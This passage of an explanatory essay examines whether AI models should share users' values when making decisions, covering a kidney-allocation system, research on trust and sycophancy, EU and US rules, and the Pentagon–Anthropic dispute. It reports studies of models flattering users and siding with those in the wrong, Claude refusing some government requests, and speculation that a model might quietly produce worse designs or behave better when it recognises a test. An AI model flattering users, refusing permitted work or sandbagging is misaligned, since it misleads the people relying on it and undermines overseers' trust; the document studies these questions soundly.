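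The researchers' system predicts the chance p that a patient will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping to the normal order has an expected cost of 1 − p, because the kidney may go to waste. Going out of order has an expected cost of β × p, where β says how bad it is to pass people over unnecessarily compared with risking the loss of a kidney. The system should therefore go out of order when

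p < 1 / (1 + β).

If β is 0.5, the value that Pollack and colleagues mainly use, the threshold is two thirds. A kidney with a 60 per cent chance of early acceptance falls below that, so it should be offered out of sequence. If β were 1, the threshold would be one half, and the same kidney should stay in the normal sequence. The prediction is the same in both cases, so anyone who objects to the decision can see that the value to dispute is β.

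The system also acts only when the uncertainty in its prediction could not change the decision. On 21,574 kidneys set aside for testing, it settled 93.5 per cent of cases with explicit rules and referred the rest for further review. This seems a strong example of what the performance view recommends, because it separates a prediction people can score from a value they have to choose.

The separation is not perfect. Acceptance within 100 offers is a proxy for whether a kidney would have gone to waste, and Pollack and colleagues acknowledge that past decisions don't show what people should have done. A single value of β also gives every unnecessary bypass the same weight, whether the person passed over is rich or poor. Setting an objective in advance doesn't make it a good one, since the health-care algorithm had a fixed objective too, but stating it openly gives people a chance to object.

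People may be more comfortable with this division of labour. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 302 participants in which the average preference for AI was 46.9 when its role was moral compliance and 34.5 when it was moral decision-making. But people's comfort doesn't ensure that an AI meant only to carry out rules will do only that.

A language model usually receives its objective in words. Suppose a hospital tells a model to give priority to patients with dependants but to be fair to those who have waited longest. The model has to decide whether a 19-year-old student counts as a dependant, whether a grandmother who looks after two toddlers has dependants, and what "fair" requires when the two instructions conflict. Each answer may be reasonable, but over a thousand patients they together set a policy that nobody at the hospital chose.

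In a study by Hosseini and colleagues, most models treated equal chances as fairer than considering a patient's past behaviour, while most people favoured the patient without the harmful history. This evidence is indirect, because the study did not test how models interpret a hospital's instructions, but it suggests that a model could follow an instruction to be fair and still do something the hospital did not intend.

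Pollack and colleagues' own work includes a milder example. They asked an agent based on GPT-6 to compare 113 of their system's rules with medical research and recommend whether to keep each rule, consider the opposite action or seek further review. They gave the agent some priorities, but it selected the papers and developed the criteria for its recommendations. This is fairly harmless in an exploratory audit that people can review, but if the agent were allocating the kidneys, its criteria would be part of the allocation policy.

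The hospital could respond by giving the language model less to interpret. The model could extract from each file the number of children under 18 the patient supports, and a published formula could combine that number with the other facts. Staff could check these numbers against the files, and a committee could decide the cases that the formula doesn't fit. For allocating kidneys, this is probably better than having a model choose the patient.

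It also gives up much of the reason for using a language model to decide. Dickerson and colleagues trained four language models on 3,960 human choices between kidney patients. The best then predicted 76.7 per cent of new choices correctly, up from 58 per cent before training. A decision tree, a simple series of questions about the patients' features, got 77.6 per cent. When a few features describe the whole decision, a hospital may not need a language model to make it. A language model is more useful when the file contains something that nobody thought to include in the formula, but then the hospital has not set the objective beforehand, and the model's own values may determine the decision.

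## Whether agreement makes people trust and use AI well

A model's recommendations may be shaped by its values or by a published formula, but either way someone usually has to decide whether to act on them. A doctor on the kidney committee may feel more comfortable following a model that gives children the same weight as she does. This section covers whether agreement makes people like her trust a model more, and whether any extra trust is warranted.

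### Trust and confidence

Psychologists who study risk were asking whether agreement leads to trust long before language models existed. Few people can check whether a pesticide is safe, so they rely on whoever regulates it. In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) proposed that people trust those who share their salient values, the values that seem to matter for the issue at hand. Someone who cares about wildlife would trust a pesticide regulator who puts wildlife first, whatever the regulator thinks about religion. A survey of Zurich students about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener fitted this theory well.

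*Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (2003) distinguishes trust, which rests on similar values, from confidence, which rests on past performance. Either can lead people to cooperate. A patient might agree to an operation because the surgeon seems to share his values, or because her last 200 operations went well. This distinction resembles the one between alignment trust and competence trust.

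Researchers have disagreed about how much trust affects people's view of a risk. Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, report that the effect depends mainly on how morally important people consider the issue and how much they think they know about it. For example, an electrician can judge a faulty socket without asking whether the manufacturer shares her values. A good safety record can reassure people that a bridge will stand, but not that the city should build it through a graveyard. If people treat AI in the same way, they will probably care more about a model's record when it decides on loans, and more about its values when it allocates kidneys. The survey by Keswani and colleagues found roughly this pattern.

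Surveys can't easily show that shared values cause trust. People who like nuclear power might trust the companies that run it and then assume that those companies share their values. Siegrist acknowledges in *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021) that most research in the field has this weakness.

Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, with advice from two advisers. One adviser's figures were typically off by 5 per cent and the other's by 20 per cent. The students learned the true risk after each of the first 16 estimates, but not after the last 16. They had earlier said whether they agreed with five statements, such as that money matters more than most things. One adviser appeared to have given the same five answers as the student, and the other the opposite answers.

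The students put more trust in the more accurate adviser, and also in the one who shared their values. The researchers found no interaction between the two effects, so they had no evidence that students relied less on shared values when the adviser was less accurate. Yet a person's views on money are a poor guide to how well they know the dangers of hang-gliding.

In the last 16 estimates, the better adviser had an influence of about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 meant equal influence. If we treat this as the weight w that students gave to the better adviser, the typical error of their estimates was

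√(w² × 5² + (1 − w)² × 20²),

or about 8.5 per cent. They could have reduced it to 5 per cent by ignoring the worse adviser. Equal weights would have increased it to about 10.3 per cent, so a student who gave more weight to the worse adviser for sharing her values paid for it in accuracy.

### Whether people trust machines for their values

These theories were about people and institutions. Siegrist has argued that a washing machine may break down but can't deceive anyone, because it has no intentions. Hurst and Sintov (2022), in *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, suspected that people see self-driving cars differently. Across four studies with 3,937 participants, they found that people who attributed more integrity to the technology were more willing to use it. Messages that made the technology seem to have more integrity also increased people's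 willingness to use it and their support for policies that favoured it. The messages did not change the cars, so the extra trust was warranted only if the messages were true.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested how sharing opinions and personality traits with a language model affects people. In 2025, they had 1,000 people in the UK each discuss one topic, such as higher taxes for the rich or experiments on animals, with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the proposal and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. They had recorded each participant's opinion and personality beforehand.

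Participants rated a model higher when it shared their opinion. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, so 0.22 means that a participant whose opinion was one standard deviation closer to the model's rated it about a fifth of a standard deviation more trustworthy.

| Rating | Effect of shared opinion | Effect of shared personality |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Competence | 0.19 | −0.06 |
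| Satisfaction | 0.16 | −0.05 |

These effects of shared opinion are modest. Participants' opinions were most closely linked to their trust when the model argued for the proposal, and even then they accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in trust ratings.

Every participant talked to the same model, GPT-5, and the researchers assigned its position at random. People on both sides thought it more competent when it agreed with them. Someone who is sure that the rich should pay more tax has some reason to think well of an adviser who reaches the same conclusion, but this model had not reached a conclusion. Although the participants could not have known this, they were still mistaken to judge it more competent for agreeing.

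Participants also found the model more persuasive when it agreed with them, yet their opinions moved more after they talked to a model that disagreed. Part of that movement may be statistical, because people who give an unusually extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, which in this experiment would look like persuasion by an opponent. Eder and colleagues chose low-stakes topics, so the results may not apply to a doctor who disagrees with a model about a patient.

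### Right advice for the wrong reasons

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people care more about sharing an adviser's conclusion or its reasons. In the study, 121 people in the US and UK completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has to choose between going to a friend's birthday party and staying home to prepare a work presentation.

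Each participant saw advice from three AI advisers, which the researchers had matched to her questionnaire. Suppose she put caring for others above achievement. The researchers then assumed that her values favoured the party, and the advisers replied roughly as follows:

- The full-agreement adviser recommended the party because being there would show her friend that she cared.
- The same-decision adviser also recommended the party, but because it would strengthen her reputation.
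- The same-reasons adviser recommended staying home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

When choosing which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision, participants picked the same-reasons adviser 40 per cent of the time, the full-agreement adviser 31 per cent and the same-decision adviser 29 per cent.

Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an adviser to offer an alternative that still respects their values. The result doesn't show that people generally prefer shared reasons, because when two advisers recommended the same decision, the one that also shared the participant's reasons did hardly better. The researchers also inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what she would do. A woman who cares more about her friends than her career might still want to stay home that evening. The same-reasons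 adviser would then have recommended what she wanted, so the study may overstate how much people like disagreement.

Participants then considered using the advisers for new tasks, without seeing what they would say. These included responding to an apology, dividing up a charitable donation and screening job candidates. For each of six tasks, participants chose an adviser to consult and an adviser to let act for them. They also decided whether to let one draft replies to friends who had asked for advice. They could refuse every adviser, and they did so more often when the AI would have more control:

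| Role | Refused every adviser |
|---|---|
| Consult it | 12% |
| Let it draft a message for review | 27% |
| Let it act | 38% |

The increase from 12 to 38 per cent is fairly good evidence that people are more reluctant to let an AI act than to ask its opinion, because both figures come from the same six tasks. The drafting figure is harder to compare, since the situations were different.

Among participants willing to use an adviser, the same-reasons adviser's lead of about 8 percentage points over the full-agreement adviser became a deficit of 6, though no adviser was now significantly more popular than another. People may enjoy hearing an alternative when they can ignore it, and worry more about the decision itself when the adviser will carry it out. But the tasks had also changed, and participants could no longer read the advice, so the change in role may not fully explain the result.

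The tasks closest to CivAI's examples were those that affected other people, such as screening job candidates. Participants refused to let any adviser act on these tasks 40 per cent of the time. When they picked one, they divided almost evenly between the adviser that fully agreed with them (32 per cent), the one that made the same decision (34) and the one that had the same reasons (34). So agreement had no detectable effect on which adviser people would let make decisions about others, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

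People with stronger preferences between the competing values were also more likely to refuse to let any adviser draft a message. Park and colleagues divided participants into three groups by the strength of that preference, and the refusal rate rose from 16 per cent in the weakest group to 41 per cent in the strongest. The finding is exploratory, but it suggests that the people who care most about a model's values may not hand over work even to a model that shares them.

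All these choices were hypothetical. Nobody sent a message or rejected a job candidate, so the experiment measured what people said they would do, not how well they would use the advice.

### Sycophancy

In these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what each adviser would say. A sycophantic model instead adapts its answer to the user.

AI models appear to commonly side with users whom other people judge to be in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault 51 per cent of the time.

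The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again.

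Nobody knows who was at fault in these conflicts. But the researchers assigned the models at random, so the two groups should have been about equally at fault on average, and at least one group must have misjudged its own behaviour. The sycophantic model's responses mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which makes it more likely that its users were the ones misled.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, report more mixed results. They compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with versions they had instructed to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. They measured how often each version agreed with users' stated views, and how accurate it was when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer. The table leaves out the mildly sycophantic version.

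| Version | Agreed with the user | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Next, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary model. Extra sycophancy did not significantly improve the ratings, perhaps because the ordinary model already agreed with people often. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could also have missed a modest improvement.

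Sycophancy did not measurably worsen the emails, and the four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. But the merits of a four-day week are a matter of opinion, and a complaint about noisy neighbours can be well written whether or not the writer is right. The harm is probably greater when the user starts out mistaken. Naveed and Fain describe earlier research by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help on a technical task could keep people from correcting their misconceptions. In a study by Rathje and colleagues, sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

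If a hospital chose between the ordinary model and the accuracy-first version based on staff ratings, it might well pick the one that gives in more easily when a doctor is wrong. Developers who train models on users' ratings have a similar problem, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is true.

Sycophancy can mislead even someone who reasons well. Suppose a manager wonders whether people who change jobs often make poor employees. She thinks it equally likely that 80 per cent of them do badly or that only 40 per cent do. She asks a model for ten examples, and it describes eight who did badly and two who did well. If these were a random sample, the odds in favour of the higher figure would be

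(0.8 / 0.4)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.6)² ≈ 28 to 1,

and she should be about 97 per cent confident in it. But suppose the model chose the examples to fit her suspicion. It would then have given her much the same mix whichever figure was true, so the examples are no evidence and she should still be 50 per cent confident.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who assumes that the examples a model gives her come from the distribution that the real world produces, when the model actually draws them from the distribution that her own hypothesis implies. In an experiment where people tried to work out a rule behind some numbers, participants who used a GPT model with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first and third rounds. The increase was small, but it shows that people's confidence can grow even when nobody has instructed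 the model to be sycophantic.

A sycophantic model would agree with almost anyone, so its agreement is weak evidence about its values. A doctor can get better evidence by asking for its view before she gives her own, or by describing the same dispute twice, once from each side. Naveed and Fain used such pairs to see how often a model told both sides they had done nothing wrong.

### When there is no right answer to check

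For many contested decisions, it is hard to say what well-placed trust would look like. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly tells him that the left path is shorter. He takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. He was right to trust the tool about distance, but distance was probably the wrong thing to ask about. He could also have waited, turned back or asked a more experienced hiker.

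Researchers usually call trust calibrated when it matches how trustworthy a system is. Benk and Sokol argue that measuring this requires a known correct answer, a fixed set of options and stable goals. A loan decision nearly meets these conditions, but many personal, legal and medical decisions do not. Benk and Sokol want AI to help people work out their goals and options as well as recommend a choice.

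They also point out that a model may change its user's preferences, and so change the standard by which she judges it. Suppose the kidney committee thinks that having children should count for as much as two and a half years of waiting, while its model uses four years. After working with the model for a year, the committee also thinks four years is right, so a survey would now show perfect agreement. That agreement might reflect better judgment if the members had learned more about what happens to children who lose a parent, but not if they had simply got used to the model's recommendations. The hospital could check by recording the members' reasons at the start and end of the year, and by putting the same question to similar doctors who had never used the model.

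This is a good objection to treating agreement as proof that trust is warranted. It is a weaker objection to calibration. Benk and Sokol partly accept this, since they find calibration useful for well-defined problems.

### More reliance and better reliance

People use advice well when they accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Agreement seems mainly to make them accept more advice. Suppose a clerk reviews a model's yes-or-no recommendations and makes the opposite decision whenever he rejects one. At first he accepts 75 per cent of the correct recommendations and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. After learning that the model shares his politics, he accepts 90 per cent of the correct ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. The table shows how many of his final decisions are correct.

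| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before he relaxes | 72% | 69% |
| After he relaxes | 76% | 62% |

The clerk has become worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones in both cases. His results still improve with the more accurate model, because he interferes less with a model that is better than he is, but they get worse with the less accurate one. Extra trust can be useful when people are too suspicious of a good system, but the clerk can't tell from a model's politics which of the two he has.

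The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence for the pattern. The students who estimated risks gave weight to shared values as well as accuracy, and the people who sorted blaps often consulted politically similar sources who were only guessing. Park and colleagues also cite research that found agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people examine its reasoning less closely. None of these experiments tested people who make consequential decisions with a model's help, so we don't know how large the effect is in a bank or hospital.

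Agreement could help people rely on a model appropriately if it concerned the values that settle the decision and the model had not adapted its answer to the user. A doctor who knows that a model gives children the same priority she does has a reason to accept its choice between a child and an adult who are otherwise similar. This agreement gives her no reason to check its estimates of their chances of survival less carefully.

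The best evidence that any kind of alignment helps people use advice comes from the card-guessing experiment, which aligned an AI's confidence with people's own and did not require shared opinions. A bank could try something similar by showing the clerk how often the model has been wrong about each kind of application. If it had been wrong less often about salaried applicants than about the self-employed, he would have a reason to accept more of its recommendations on the first group and fewer on the second, even if he disagreed with its political opinions.

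## What laws and government buyers have required

European law relies heavily on people who review a model's recommendations. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants, deciding whom to dismiss, judging whether someone can repay a loan, assessing claims for public benefits and sorting emergency patients by urgency. CivAI had similar decisions in mind when it called for models to share our opinions, but the Act doesn't require anyone to find out what a model's opinions are.

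### Europe and California

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose, and its instructions to state how accurate it is. The system must also cope as well as possible with faults, errors and unexpected behaviour by its users. Article 14 requires that human supervisors be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. Other articles require developers to check their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and let people ask for an explanation of the system's part in a decision that seriously affects them.

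Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

The rules on accuracy and robustness fit the performance view, while those on oversight and explanations are closer to the conduct view. But the Act sets no numerical minimum for accuracy. A bank might also be able to legally use an accurate lending model that marked down applicants who mentioned hunting, because discrimination law does not generally protect hunters.

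The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The preamble's examples are automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting with no human involvement. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. With narrow exceptions, automated decisions also can't use sensitive information about the person, such as their religion or political opinions, but Article 22 sets no requirements for the model's own opinions.

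A company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having someone approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score, as the German company SCHUFA does for banks, can itself count as an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend.

In 2026, California banned employers from leaving a decision to fire someone entirely to AI. A person must take part in the decision, but the Wisconsin bail trial suggests that this person may not know when to overrule the model.

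### The American rules on "woke AI"

The US government has come closer to judging models by their politics. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The director of the White House budget office, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply them:

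- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

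These conditions are mostly about conduct. The five model configurations that gave Trump's second term low scores could probably all meet them, because someone had asked for their judgment and a leaning that a model picks up from training data is not one its developer intentionally put there. A model that added criticism of the president to a summary of hospital statistics would be harder to defend, at least if its developer had trained it to do this.

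The order is less neutral about what counts as ideology. It cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma, but none from the political right. Vought's memo omits the example.

Vendors show that they comply mainly by supplying documents. Agencies must ask for an acceptable use policy; a summary of the model, its data or the wider system; guidance for users; and a way to report answers that break the rules. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about training, hidden instructions and filters, and request the results of tests for political bias. In one such test, the vendor might prompt the model for 100 arguments in favour of gun control and 100 against, using matching wording. If the model refused two of the first set and 15 of the second, the agency would have reason to investigate, regardless of how the model answered when asked for its own view. An agency can end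 the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach.

Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides little scrutiny of existing contracts. This criticism of the minimum requirements seems fair, since a vendor could meet them without testing for political bias. Companies may still have commercial reasons to test for it. After David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, the company defended Claude's neutrality and said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

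Neutrality is also a better standard for answering questions than for making decisions. Suppose a health agency uses a model to rank clinics for a grant, and the model has to weigh the poverty of one town against the remoteness of another. Ranking either town's clinic first could be truthful and nonpartisan. The rules allow the agency to put its own priorities in the instructions, but it would have to decide on them first. Vought sensibly accepts that the two principles won't matter equally everywhere, and he expects truth-seeking to matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

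### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Vought's memo encourages agencies to apply its rules to national security systems but does not require them to, and the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has tested what a military buyer can demand.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could identify a target and launch a strike by itself.

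That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its reasons appear in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company added that dropping the restrictions would contradict its values.

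The Pentagon thought these decisions belonged to the government. On 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use an emergency law to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

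Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws meant to keep dangerous technology out of government systems.

Later that month, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and technology, gave another reason. He told CNBC that the Pentagon could not let a company "pollute" its supply chain with a "different policy preference" built into its model. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that he blamed Anthropic's constitution for this preference. He warned that soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons and body armour, but said the designation was not meant to punish Anthropic, according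 to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*.

Semafor quotes Michael as saying that he did not want the defence company Lockheed Martin to design weapons with Claude, but that Boeing was welcome to use it for commercial jets. This position is narrower than Trump's order or Hegseth's announcement, and easier to defend, because it limits the objection to particular decisions.

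### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mostly for the company. The law in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin thought the law was aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. In his memo recommending the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access or alter a model after installing it on military systems, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on its distrust of the company.

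Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The two restrictions had been in place for years while officials gave the company security clearances and praised its work. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, just after the designation, he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work.

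These facts are fairly strong evidence that publicity affected the decision. But in the memo, Michael also complained about the contract terms, so publicity may not have been the only reason. Someone can also want to use a powerful model and sincerely believe that depending on it is dangerous. For example, a general might want Claude to look for software flaws but not to choose targets.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that have stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. He also wrote that a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The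 majority rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

The two courts applied different laws. The law applied in Washington covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or control how it works. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training restrictions into Claude as manipulation, whatever the developer's motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after installation, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could, in theory, supply updates.

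Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as this kind of risk. Her reading makes it easier to distinguish a saboteur from a supplier that says in advance what it won't sell. The majority's reading better suits a commander who needs to know whether a tool will work, since a refusal can lead to deaths whether or not anyone meant harm. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover almost any developer. The law does require the Pentagon to find that an exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, which should limit how often it uses this power.

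Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports its argument that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Contractors still have to keep Claude out of the Pentagon work that the surviving designation covers.

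### Terms, refusals and values

The Pentagon's objections to Anthropic's contract terms, Claude's refusals and Claude's values are separate, and each needs different evidence. The two restrictions in the contract were not built into the military version of Claude. The company couldn't enforce them technologically or see what the military asked the model to do. Anthropic could have attached the same restrictions to a model trained to do anything its user wanted.

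The strongest objection is to Anthropic's terms. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If missiles were approaching, people could die while the Pentagon waited for the company to answer the phone. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. These are good reasons to choose another supplier, but they do not show that Anthropic would secretly damage its product. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from anyone it liked.

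Refusals are a matter of performance, because a model is useless for a task it won't do. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon could measure how often the military version refuses. By the rule of three, 3,000 realistic tasks without a refusal would put the rate below about one in 1,000, though a real war might produce requests that nobody had tested. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a serious concern, but it applies to other companies'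 models too.

Michael's remark about body armour concerns Claude's values. A model that disapproved of a war might follow every instruction and still produce slightly worse designs. The government also told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance to reflect its "moral and policy judgments". Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and Michael's public remarks gave no example of defective armour. The Pentagon could check for worse designs by having engineers compare those made with Claude and with a rival, without knowing which was which, though Claude might behave better if it recognised the test. Asking Claude whether it supported the war would be even less informative, because models' answers to abstract questions tend to predict their choices poorly.

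### When the buyer, the developer and the public differ

Suppose the military can legally buy records of where people's phones have been, and an officer asks a model to list everyone who attended a protest. The Pentagon might want the list, and Anthropic might consider it mass surveillance. The public would probably be divided, and the protesters might feel differently from everyone else. Requiring the model to share "our" opinions would not settle whether it should make the list.

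Hegseth answered that the president and the American people should decide, not "unelected tech executives". This is a strong argument against letting Anthropic set military policy. As Estlund argued about experts, the company's knowledge of AI does not give it authority over everyone else. But the argument doesn't justify giving the Pentagon unlimited authority. Officials answer to Congress and the courts, and a department's desire for surveillance doesn't mean the people in the phone records have agreed to it.

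Both sides could partly avoid this problem by asking the model to obey the law rather than share anyone's opinions. People who disagree about a war can accept a standard like "all lawful uses", much as soldiers follow lawful orders they dislike. Anthropic replies that the law has not caught up with what AI can do. Congress could pass rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons that apply to every supplier. Those rules would have more legitimacy than a company's terms or a department's demands.

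Requiring agreement with the buyer would also be unstable, because a model trained to share one administration's policy preferences might be unacceptable to the next. The requirement would also be hard to reconcile with the order on "woke AI", which directs developers not to build partisan judgments into their models. Michael could say that he wants a model with no policy preferences. That seems possible for a program that only calculates how thick a piece of armour must be, but a model that recommends whether to bomb a weapons store beside a block of flats has to give some weight to the people in the flats. The Pentagon could choose that weight itself and test whether the model applied it, but first it would have to say how many civilian deaths it would accept to destroy the weapons.
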